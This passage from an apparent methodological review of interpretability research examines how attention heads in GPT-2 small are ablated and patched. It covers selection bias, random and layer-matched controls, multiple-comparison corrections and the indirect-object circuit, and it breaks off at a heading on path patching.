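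Accuracy on the additions was 0%, but the average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,700 and could still rise or fall. Huang therefore used log-probability to select and test the heads. The smaller DistilGPT2 also scored 0% on the additions, but its accuracy on the copying task was only 90.0%, while GPT-2 small's was near-perfect.

An intervention also can't raise a score that is already at its maximum. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports 18 combinations of model and intervention in a study of sycophancy and lying. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the measured rate was already at its maximum of 1.00, and two kinds of ablation had no detectable effect. Activation patching on the same model did have a detectable effect, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the ablations that the heads were irrelevant.

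The logit difference also avoids these limits for sentences about cause and effect. But a change in a score doesn't always show that a head contributes to the task. If a model always fails at addition and ablating a head lowers the log-probability of the correct sum, the head may have been helping the model produce numbers of any kind, but it is very unlikely to have been helping the model add.

### Which heads to compare with

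Some head always has the largest effect, whether or not any head has a special role. If none of the 144 heads had any effect and the measurements contained only independent random error, the five largest would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero. If that average were then tested on the same data as if the five heads had been chosen in advance, it would be almost five of its own standard errors above zero. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this circular analysis. The usual remedy is to select heads on one part of the data and test them on another.

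Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effect on the first half, and measured their effect on the second. The five were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0 (0.10 also appears in work on plausible word pairs). In the second half, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so random error had little effect on the ranking.

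But both halves came from the same generator, with the same four-word format and full stop, so a head that responds to some quirk of the format would pass this test. Huang also used only one way of splitting the data. For sentences about cause and effect, the held-out part should contain different actions, places and wordings. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against treating dependent observations as independent. If the head's effect depends mostly on the action, a hundred sentences built from ten actions are closer to ten observations than to a hundred.

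The held-out effect still needs a standard of comparison, because removing any head may do some harm. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and averaged their effects in the same way. The mean was 0.029 nats, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. No set reached 0.412. The p-value for such a comparison is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is the number that did at least as well as the selected heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000 this gives 0.001, which is the lowest value that 1,000 draws can produce.

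Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, whose output is available to every later layer. Heads there may matter more for any task, and a random set will mostly contain heads from later layers. Huang's layer-matched controls therefore replace each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer. These sets had a higher mean effect than the random sets, 0.051 nats, but again none of the 1,000 had an effect as large as that of the selected heads, so layer position alone does not explain the result.

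A control that removes the same number of heads from each layer can run out of unselected heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes ablating up to 512 heads of a kind more common in late layers of a reasoning model. In some layers, more than half of the heads were selected, so the control had to include some of the selected heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so the same overlap occurs when a claim covers seven or more heads in one layer.

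Controls can also overturn a claim. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked heads in a model of single-cell gene activity by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. Removing up to 50 of the top-ranked heads caused no significant loss of performance, while removing random heads did. This suggests that the ranking picked out heads the task did not need. Without the random-head control, one could have concluded that the model was robust to losing any 50 heads.

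Huang's averages come from removing one head at a time, but the effect of removing several heads together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example with four heads from the first layer of another transformer. Removing each head alone lowered accuracy on a test task by between 0.012 and 0.247, and the four drops sum to 0.366. Removing all four together lowered it by 0.692, from 0.843 to 0.151. The joint drop may be larger because the remaining heads compensate when only one is missing. Removing a matched set of four other heads left accuracy at 0.847, even though it raised the model's general prediction loss almost as much. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for the task specifically, and not just for predicting text in general.

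Huang's five heads did not pass a comparable test. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on the additions by 0.139 nats. By subtraction, removing one of them also worsened performance on the additions by about 0.273 nats, compared with about 0.018 for a random head. Heads that matter this much for an unrelated task may have a more general function. Among random sets, 7.8% showed at least as large a difference between the tasks (p = 0.078). Huang then committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 examples per task. The selected heads again had a larger effect than both kinds of control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274.

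| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between faulty and correct ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Top-five heads in common | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out effect of selected heads on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Same, random sets | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Same, layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on additions, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Same, random sets | 0.011 | 0.023 |
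| p for this difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

DistilGPT2 has six layers and 72 heads, and its five selected heads did pass the specificity test. The procedure can therefore detect specificity, at least in a model closely related to GPT-2 small. Huang did not test models from any other family.

The result for GPT-2 small is inconclusive. As Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect one. Addition problems are a poor comparison task, for the reason given above, and Huang tried no other. Testing more sentences might not settle the matter, because the p-value here describes how the selected heads rank among other sets of heads. More sentences would make the estimate of each head's effect more precise, but would not remove the real differences between heads. A comparison task that the model can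 do, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the table", would be more informative.

Huang was right to test the difference between the two tasks directly, which studies often fail to do. Makin and Orban de Xivry show with simulated data that two nearly identical effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. So even if head 10.0 had a significant effect on "because" sentences and a non-significant one on "but" sentences, concluding that the head is specific to "because" would require a test of the difference.

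None of Huang's five heads is a name mover head, although the task consists of repeating an earlier word. Zeroing may exaggerate the importance of early heads, because so much later computation depends on them, and compensation by other heads may hide the importance of late ones. It could also hide the importance of the late heads that Lee and colleagues connect with cause and effect.

### Testing all 144 heads

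An experimenter without a particular head in mind may test all 144. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the expected number of false alarms is the number of tests times 0.05, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains for a different kind of search. Here that is 7.2. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be above 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here 144, so a head needs a p-value below about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.00035, and accepts every head up to that point. On average, at most 5% of the accepted heads are false alarms. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that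 Bonferroni is valid however the tests depend on one another, while Benjamini–Hochberg requires positive dependence. Tests of different heads on the same sentences are dependent, but may not be positively dependent. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for a first search for candidates, and Bonferroni for a claim about a specific head.

These thresholds affect how many random control sets an experiment needs. With 1,000 sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so no head could pass the Bonferroni threshold, which requires at least 2,879 sets. Huang's main result doesn't need the correction because it tests only one set of five heads, chosen beforehand using the first half of the data.

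Correcting for multiple tests does not protect against a badly chosen null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis made no such correction. The paper finds similar false signals of sentiment in a language model with random weights. A correction removes the easy cases, but it can leave effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than the same analysis finds in a random network. The paper suggests repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. For ablation, one could select five heads in a randomised GPT-2 and test them on held-out sentences. If ablating them also has a larger effect than ablating their matched controls, then the same result in the trained model shows only that some heads have more influence than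 others, which may be true of any network.

Matching by layer limits how small the p-value for a single head can be. Head 10.0 has eleven neighbours in its layer, so even if its effect is larger than all of theirs, the formula gives p = 1/12, or 0.083. Adding the heads of layers 9 and 11 lowers the minimum to 1/36, or 0.028, but makes the match looser.

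## Ablation applied to meaning: the heads said to detect plausible word pairs

Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that respond to whether a pair of words is plausible, such as "plate" with "shatter" as opposed to "letter" with "shatter". Ryu then removed these heads together and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. The study concerns word pairs, not cause and effect, but an experimenter could easily use the same method on heads that are supposed to track causes, and it would have the same weaknesses there.

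### Choosing heads by their attention

The sentences come from an experiment on human readers by Cunnings and Sturt. One includes the phrase "the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". The other three versions replace "plate" with "letter", "cup" with "tie", or both. The plate or letter is the object of "shattered", while the cup or tie is a distractor that the verb doesn't act on. There are 32 such sets of four versions, and Ryu dropped any set in which a key word was not a single token.

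Ryu measured the surprisal of the verb in bits, using logarithms to base 2. For the object, the plausibility effect is

surprisal(shattered | letter) − surprisal(shattered | plate) = log₂ (p(shattered | plate) / p(shattered | letter))

In the intact GPT-2 small, the effect was 4.81 bits, so the verb was typically about 28 times as probable after a noun that suited it. A suitable distractor lowered the verb's surprisal by 1.57 bits, though this was marginally significant (p = 0.06). Human readers also slowed at the verb when either noun was a poor fit. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three models that use context from both sides of a word, matched the human pattern less well.

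To find the heads responsible, Ryu recorded how strongly each head attends from the verb back to the noun. A head scores a point whenever the plausible noun receives more attention than the implausible one, however small the difference. Ryu kept the heads that scored above 70% for both objects and distractors, a threshold he set at his own discretion. Ryu reports that eighteen heads passed but lists nineteen. Six are in the first two layers (0.1, 0.5, 0.10, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.11), seven in layers 3 to 6 (3.0, 4.3, 4.4, 4.10, 5.10, 5.11 and 6.6) and six in layers 7 to 10 (7.1, 7.9, 8.3, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7). Heads 1.6 and 5.10 scored highest, at about 95%. Head 10.0, the name mover that also influences "because" sentences, is not on the list.

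The test favours heads that respond to word association, because a head had to pass with distractors too. The butler did not shatter the cup, yet a head could pass only if "shattered" attended more to "cup" than to "tie". A head that tracked what happened to what would not be expected to do this.

Luck cannot explain the number of heads that passed. With 32 sets, scoring above 70% means winning at least 23 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, the probability would be

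P(at least 23 of 32) = Σ C(32, i) / 2³² ≈ 0.010, summing over i from 23 to 32

A head would then have a probability of about 0.0001 of passing for both noun types, so we would expect 0.014 of the 144 heads to pass. The results for the two noun types may not be independent, but even if every head that passed one test also passed the other, we would expect only 1.4 heads to pass both.

However, ruling out chance establishes very little. A head's attention depends on the vectors at the two positions, so any consistent preference among words can raise its score above 70%. For example, a head might attend more to names of hard objects, regardless of the verb, or to nouns whose vectors resemble the verb's vector.

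Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched GPT-2 small for heads that attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, such as from the second "doctor" to the first in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Four heads stood out (0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0), and all are on Ryu's list. If the nineteen heads on that list had been drawn at random from the model's 144, the chance of including all four would be about 1 in 4,400, although both searches may favour early heads for other reasons.

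Balogh also varied how similar the earlier word was to the later one, using the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Attention fell steadily as similarity fell. At a similarity of 0.9, head 0.5 gave the earlier word 17% of the attention it gave an exact repeat, and head 1.11 gave it 50%. At similarities of 0.4 to 0.5, attention from most of these heads was down to background level. A noun and a verb may well be less similar than that, but Ryu's test counts even a tiny difference. If "plate" is slightly closer to "shattered" than "letter" is, a head that matches similar words could pass even if it didn't otherwise distinguish things that can shatter from things that can't.

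Replacing "shattered" with a verb that suits letters, such as "tore", would reveal heads that prefer plates regardless of the verb. Including some pairs in which the implausible noun's vector is closer to the verb's would separate the effect of plausibility from that of vector similarity.

The attention result also has weak support in another study. In *Illusion of Plausibility with Large Language Models*, Zeng and Doumas (2024) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on related materials and again found that implausible nouns raised surprisal, but they describe their results on attention patterns as "promising but non-significant".

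### What happened when Ryu removed the heads

Ryu removed heads by zeroing their attention. This sets each head's mixture to zero before the output projection, so it avoids the implementation error that Huang found. For the random comparison, Ryu drew 100 sets of eighteen heads and averaged the resulting surprisals. The table gives the plausibility effects in bits, with standard errors in brackets.

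| Heads removed | Effect of the object (plate or letter) | Effect of the distractor (cup or tie) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 (0.84) | 1.57 (0.84) |
| Selected heads | 0.77 (0.53) | 0.71 (0.54) |
| Eighteen random heads, average | 2.40 (0.69) | 1.70 (0.69) |
| Head 0.10 only | 1.29 (0.61) | 1.40 (0.61) |

Neither effect was significant when the selected heads were ablated (p = 0.15 for the object and 0.19 for the distractor), but both were when random heads were ablated instead. Ryu concludes that the selected heads together support the model's sensitivity to plausibility, though some contribute much more than others.

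Removing random sets of eighteen heads cut the object effect in half. Removing the selected heads lowered it by 4.04 bits and removing random ones lowered it by 2.41, so about 60% of the loss would be expected from removing any eighteen heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also reports large losses from random removal in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size. Removing random heads there destroyed 63.5% of the model's benefit from seeing a block of text repeated, and 97.1% when the random heads also matched the tested heads by layer. The paper therefore treats its GPT-Neo result as a caveat and not as evidence.

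Kadem and Zheng take two tests from Jacovi and Goldberg for any account of which components matter. Removing the components it names should do substantial damage, and removing the others should not. Ryu's selection passes the first test but does poorly on the second, because removing a random set of heads also does damage, and such a set consists mostly of heads that the attention test rejected.

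What remains is the gap between 0.77 and 2.40. One effect is significant and the other is not, but, as Makin and Orban de Xivry warn, that does not show that they differ. The difference is 1.63 bits. If the two estimates were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.69² + 0.53²) ≈ 0.87

which gives z ≈ 1.9 and p ≈ 0.06. They are not independent, because they use the same sentences, and a test that compared the two conditions sentence by sentence would probably be more sensitive. Ryu doesn't report one.

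The remaining 0.77 bits may also be a real effect, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.8 bits. Ryu's regression doesn't account for which sentences share a verb, so differences between common and rare verbs count as noise and widen that interval. A paired analysis might show that some sensitivity to plausibility remains.

Ryu averaged the results from the 100 random sets, which hides how much they vary. A more direct test would count how many of the 100 left an effect of 0.77 or less. If none did, the formula (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is that count and B is the number of random sets, would give p ≈ 0.01. The random sets should also match the selected heads by layer, because six of the nineteen listed heads are in the first two layers, where a random set of nineteen would have about three.

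### The part played by head 0.10

Ryu also removed the selected heads one at a time, both in descending order of attention score and in random order. In both cases, the object effect dropped sharply when head 0.10 was removed. Removing 0.10 alone reduced the effect from 4.81 to 1.29 bits, which is 87% of the drop from removing all the selected heads. The other heads account for the remaining 0.52 bits, which is less than one standard error of either estimate.

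If Ryu drew from all 144 heads, only one random set in eight would contain head 0.10, while the selected set always does. The table therefore largely compares sets with 0.10 to sets without it. If the random sets with 0.10 left an object effect between 0 and 1.29 bits, those without it must have left between 2.56 and 2.74 bits on average to produce the overall mean of 2.40.

The experiment lacks a control that removes all the selected heads except head 0.10. If the object effect stays at about 2.6 bits under that control, the other selected heads matter no more than random heads, and the attention test has contributed nothing to the result. If the effect falls well below 2.6 bits, the test has found other heads that matter. A second control would remove head 0.10 and seventeen random heads to see whether the effect still falls as low as 0.77 bits.

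Ryu's gradual removal gives a rough version of the first control, because heads with higher attention scores than head 0.10 had been removed before the sharp drop. Head 0.10 had an unremarkable score. Ryu reasonably concludes that how well a head's attention picks out plausible nouns is a poor predictor of how much the model depends on that head.

The distractors provide better evidence for the selection as a whole. Their effect was almost unchanged without head 0.10 (1.40 bits) and unchanged or slightly higher without random heads (1.70), but it fell to 0.71 without the selected heads. It fell gradually as Ryu removed the selected heads, as one would expect if many heads each contributed a little. But the difference between 1.70 and 0.71 is only about 1.1 standard errors, by the same calculation as before. With at most 32 sets of sentences, the result is worth following up but too uncertain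 to count as a finding yet.

Head 0.10 matters for text in general. Ryu removed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured the model's mean surprisal on a 41-sentence Hans Christian Andersen story. For 95% of the heads, the change was under 0.1 bits, but removing 0.10 raised surprisal from 5.47 to 7.27 bits. (The paper calls these figures perplexities, but perplexity usually means 2 raised to the mean surprisal, which rose from about 44 to about 154.) In the plausibility sentences, removing 0.10 raised the verb's surprisal by 2.79 bits on average, compared with 1.89 bits for removing eighteen random heads.

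Such general damage can reduce the plausibility effect even if the head has nothing to do with plausibility. A model that could no longer use the earlier words would give "shattered" the same probability after "plate" as after "letter", so the effect would be zero. If the preference for "are" after "The keys on the table" also shrank by about 73%, there would be no reason to connect the head with plausibility in particular.

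The result of removing head 0.10 doesn't fit this explanation very well. General damage should shrink both plausibility effects, but the object effect fell by 73% and the distractor effect by only 11%. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal proportional losses. Still, 0.10 may do something that matters more for the object, which is further back in the sentence.

Huang's results also suggest that heads 0.10 and 0.0 have a general role, since both are among the five heads that mattered for additions as well as copying. Wang and colleagues list 0.10 among the heads that attend to an earlier copy of the same word. A control set that contains 0.10 or 0.0 can therefore look much more important than other control sets.

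Balogh's ablations show how unstable such controls can be. Balogh removed heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 together and compared them with ten random selections of other heads from the same layers. With zero ablation, the control results had a standard deviation of 219%, which made the comparison useless. With mean ablation, the standard deviation was 1.7%. Two of the four control heads had to come from layer 0, so about a fifth of the selections would have included head 0.10, which may explain some of the spread under zero ablation.

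The choice of replacement also reversed Balogh's main result. After zero ablation, perplexity rose by 14.3% on sentences with a repeated word and hardly changed on the others, suggesting that the four heads only handle repetition. After mean ablation, it rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on those without. Balogh trusts the second result and concludes that the heads have broader roles. Ryu's selection includes these four heads, and Ryu used only zero ablation, so the plausibility experiment needs to be rerun with mean ablation before anyone relies on the size of its effects.

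### Whether attention weights explain predictions

Ryu's selection assumes that a head's attention shows the head's function. Researchers debated a similar idea in 2019, using older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text in both directions and then apply a single layer of attention. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should give different predictions.

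Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure (how much the output changes with small changes to each word) was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one negative review, the network attended heavily to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output for that review by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

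Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substituted weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, which left them a great deal of freedom in choosing them. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same answer also doesn't show that the first set played no part.

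To test whether the tasks needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks whose attention was fixed to be equal for every word. On one news task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights could hardly have made a difference. On a task about diabetes, it lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also tried different sets of weights in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights trained to differ as much as possible from the learned ones while preserving the original predictions. The learned weights evidently carried usable information about which words matter.

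Both sides can be right, because they were asking different questions. Attention weights can contain information about which words matter without showing that a particular prediction depends on them. Likewise, the attention of Ryu's heads distinguishes plausible from implausible nouns, in some sense, but this is evidence about where the heads attend, not about how later layers use the result.

Jain and Wallace's results also suggest caution about GPT-2. In networks that averaged word vectors without first mixing information between words, attention agreed with the gradient measure much better, at about 0.65 for film reviews. Once a network has mixed this information, the vector at one position contains information about other words, as it does in GPT-2 from layer 1 onwards. When a head in layer 8 attends from "shattered" to "cup", it may be picking up information about "plate" that an earlier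 head moved to the position of "cup".

Holding a head's attention fixed would usefully extend Ryu's design. One could make head 0.10 attend equally to all the words available to it, leave the rest of the head intact, and measure the plausibility effect again. If the effect survived, it could not depend on the head attending more to one noun than another, even though removing the whole head is very damaging. This test would separate where the head attends from everything else it does, which zeroing the head cannot do.

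### Two later studies that select heads and then remove them

Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, selected a head of GPT-2 small by correlation, but removing it made almost no difference. They treat words as interacting spins, like the atoms of a magnet, and use this to predict how much each head should favour a right answer over a wrong one. In practice, the prediction is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference, except that they compute the head's output from the original word vectors. For a head in layer 3, this leaves out everything that layers 0 to 2 add.

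Across 20 factual questions, the prediction for head 3.5 had a correlation of about −0.70 with the model's actual logit difference. Bhattacharjee and Lee call the head antagonistic, meaning it pushes against the right answer when the model as a whole favours it. But head 3.5 was chosen for having the strongest correlation among 144 heads on only 20 prompts, and the choice was not confirmed on new prompts. A correlation of that size has a p-value of roughly 0.0006 to 0.0007, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00035. If all 144 true correlations were zero, at least one head would still show a correlation this strong about one time in ten.

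The ablation used a single prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", with "herbivores" as the right answer and "omnivores" as the wrong one. With all heads intact, the logit difference was −0.85, so the model preferred the wrong answer. Removing an antagonistic head should have raised the difference, but removing head 3.5 lowered it slightly, to −0.88. Removing head 0.0, a control chosen because its predictions correlated poorly with the output, lowered it to −1.72.

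Bhattacharjee and Lee suggest that head 0.0 has a hidden role specific to this prompt. A simpler explanation, which Huang's results support, is that many kinds of prediction get worse without 0.0, especially when zeros replace its output. One prompt is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does show that a single control head is not enough, because the choice of control can matter more than the head under test. Bhattacharjee and Lee write in their summary that ablation confirmed a causal link, but these numbers do not support that for head 3.5.

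In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) come closer to cause and effect. They gave people and language models 433 short problems about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People were right 71% of the time. The main ablations used the instruction-tuned version of gemma-4-12b, a much newer and larger model than GPT-2 small. It was right 61% of the time, and its errors resembled human errors more closely than any other model's did.

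For every problem, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote two kinds of variants. Some changed a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Others changed the relation that decides the answer, such as "North of" becoming "South of". They then measured how much the model's preference changed when they replaced a head's activity with its activity on each kind of variant. They call a head content-sensitive if it responded more to the details, and abstraction-sensitive if it responded more to the relation.

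Setting the content-sensitive heads to zero made the model's pattern of answers much less like the human pattern. Averaged across different numbers of removed heads, the correlation with human accuracy was about 0.20 lower than after removing abstraction-sensitive heads and 0.21 lower than after removing random heads. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads therefore had about as little effect as removing random ones. When Studdiford and Lupyan pooled fifteen models, the difference between removing content-sensitive heads and removing random heads was 0.12. They conclude that both people and models handle such problems largely by matching patterns of content.

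The controls leave room for doubt. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, but the random heads were not matched by layer, and there were only five random draws for each number of heads. Given the results for GPT-2 small's heads 0.10 and 0.0, it would be useful to know whether ablating other early heads does as much damage. The main experiment also appears to have used the same problems to select the heads and to test them. A second experiment with new problems gave the same ordering, but it selected the heads again for those problems.

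Accuracy is a separate question from resemblance to people. In the pooled results, removing content-sensitive heads again hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. For gemma-4-12b alone, the coefficient has the opposite sign. If the paper codes the comparison the same way throughout, removing random heads hurt that model's accuracy more. The content-sensitive heads would then account for which problems are hard for the model without being especially important for solving them.

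A third comparison suggests that removing even well-chosen heads can have little effect in a larger model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes removing heads linked to distinguishing the senses of ambiguous words. In a model with 14 million parameters, this harmed the model's ability to separate the senses measurably more than removing baseline heads did. In a model with 410 million parameters, the extra harm was very small, and there was none in the layer that separated the senses best.

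## Patching a head between two contrasting sentences

Zeroing head 0.10 damages so many kinds of prediction that the effect on any one of them is hard to interpret. Activation patching is narrower, because it changes the head's contribution only where that contribution depends on the chosen difference between two sentences. Most of what researchers know about patching heads in GPT-2 small comes from indirect object identification, the task on which Wang and colleagues traced 26 heads. In their example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

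### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the experimenter stores every head's output. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and the answer becomes "John". In the patched run, the model processes the altered sentence again, but the experimenter replaces one head's output with the one stored from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that head as usual.

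Let L be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the last position. The normalised score is

score = (L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

Suppose L is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 0.2 in the patched run. The patch raised L by 1.2, and the clean and corrupted runs differ by 4.0, so the score is 1.2/4.0 = 0.3. A score of 0 means the patch left L unchanged, and a score of 1 means it restored L to its clean value. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a head that lowers L in the clean run usually has a negative score. The heads' scores need not add up to 1, because patching an early head also changes what later heads do.

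The score becomes unreliable when L is similar in the clean and corrupted runs, because the score is divided by the gap between them. When the gap is 4.0, an error of 0.1 in L_patched shifts the score by only 0.025. But if L is 0.5 in the clean run and 0.3 in the corrupted run, the same error shifts the score by 0.5, and a head with no effect can appear to restore half the behaviour. Averaging scores across prompts makes this worse, since a few prompts with tiny gaps can dominate the average. Averaging L over the prompts before dividing is safer.

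Zhang and Nanda found a similar distortion in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. An earlier study of arithmetic had used a measure that divides by the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. That probability was usually tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnified the differences between layers. Sentences about cause and effect carry the same risk, because GPT-2 small distinguishes causes from effects only weakly. An experimenter should set a minimum gap in advance and also report the unnormalised differences.

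The two sentences also need the same number of tokens if the patch covers every position. Otherwise a head's output at "pack" in one sentence may end up at "to" in the other.

### Restoring activity and corrupting it

The patch above puts clean activity into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising does the opposite and puts corrupted activity into a clean run. They interpret a successful denoising patch as evidence that the head's clean activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and damage from noising as evidence that this activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

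These are different properties, as a made-up network with two heads, A and B, shows. In an AND arrangement, the network gives the right answer only if both heads carry clean information. In an OR arrangement, either head is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which the two contributions simply add up. Write 1 for the clean output and 0 for the corrupted output:

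| Arrangement | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| OR | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |
| Sum of two halves | rises from 0 to 0.5 | falls from 1 to 0.5 |

Restoring A alone has no effect in the AND arrangement because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A alone has no effect in the OR arrangement because B is still clean. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a head is irrelevant. In a real model, two heads can behave like an AND if the later one needs the earlier one's output, or like an OR if they do the same job.

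A head can also be "sufficient" in a patching experiment without computing the answer on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output in a corrupted run brings back the answer, but only because that output was stored from a run in which everything before the neuron was clean. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Similarly, the clean output of head 10.0 incorporates the work of ten earlier layers. If restoring it brings back a preference for "airport" in the packing sentence, the head may only be passing on what earlier components computed.

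Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference between the two directions. Write Y for the output, with the run first and the patched head second:

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, corrupted head)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean head) − Y(corrupted)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

Y(clean) − Y(clean, corrupted head) − Y(corrupted, clean head) + Y(corrupted)

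The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is 1 for the AND arrangement, −1 for the OR arrangement and 0 for the sum. It cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how much changing the sentence changes the head's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the head, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. Patching between two very similar sentences should therefore give similar results in both directions.

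### A patch can only find what differs

Patching a head that has the same output in both runs changes nothing, however important the head is. For example, patching between the sentences about the Colosseum and the Louvre would miss a component that only detects that the text is in English.

The following table lists several ways to corrupt the sentence about Mary and John. It adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda and adds one case that Wang and colleagues used.

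| The three names, in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (clean) | Mary | – |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The names, but not which position is repeated |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | Which position is repeated, but not the answer |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer and which position is repeated |
| Mary, John, Alice | none | Whether any name is repeated |
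| Alice, Bob, Carol | none | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

A head that only detects that some name occurs twice will not show up in the first three contrasts. A head that stores the value of a name will show up when the names change, even if the repetition stays in the same place. In the contrast between "Mary, John, John" and "John, Mary, John", the answer is "Mary" in both sentences, so L_clean and L_corrupted are almost equal. This makes the normalised score useless, but the unnormalised change in L still works.

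Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting the search with pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, which help to narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished explanation, they recommend sentences that vary everything the explanation mentions. The experimenter then corrupts all the components outside the explanation and checks that the behaviour remains.

### The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit

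Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. They call the part of the model that carries out a task a "circuit", and they found seven classes of heads in the circuit for this task. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
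| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 (fuzzy), 5.9 (fuzzy) | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, also signalling the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its score |
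| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter mainly when the name movers are missing |

The label "fuzzy" marks heads with less distinct attention patterns. Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also noticeably to the words between them. Unlike the two regular duplicate token heads, it does not attend to repeats in sequences of random tokens. In ordinary web text, it attends strongly to the current token, and it also attends to an earlier occurrence when the token is a repeated name. The label therefore describes only part of the head's behaviour, which fits the broad damage Ryu and Huang found when they removed the head.

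### Path patching

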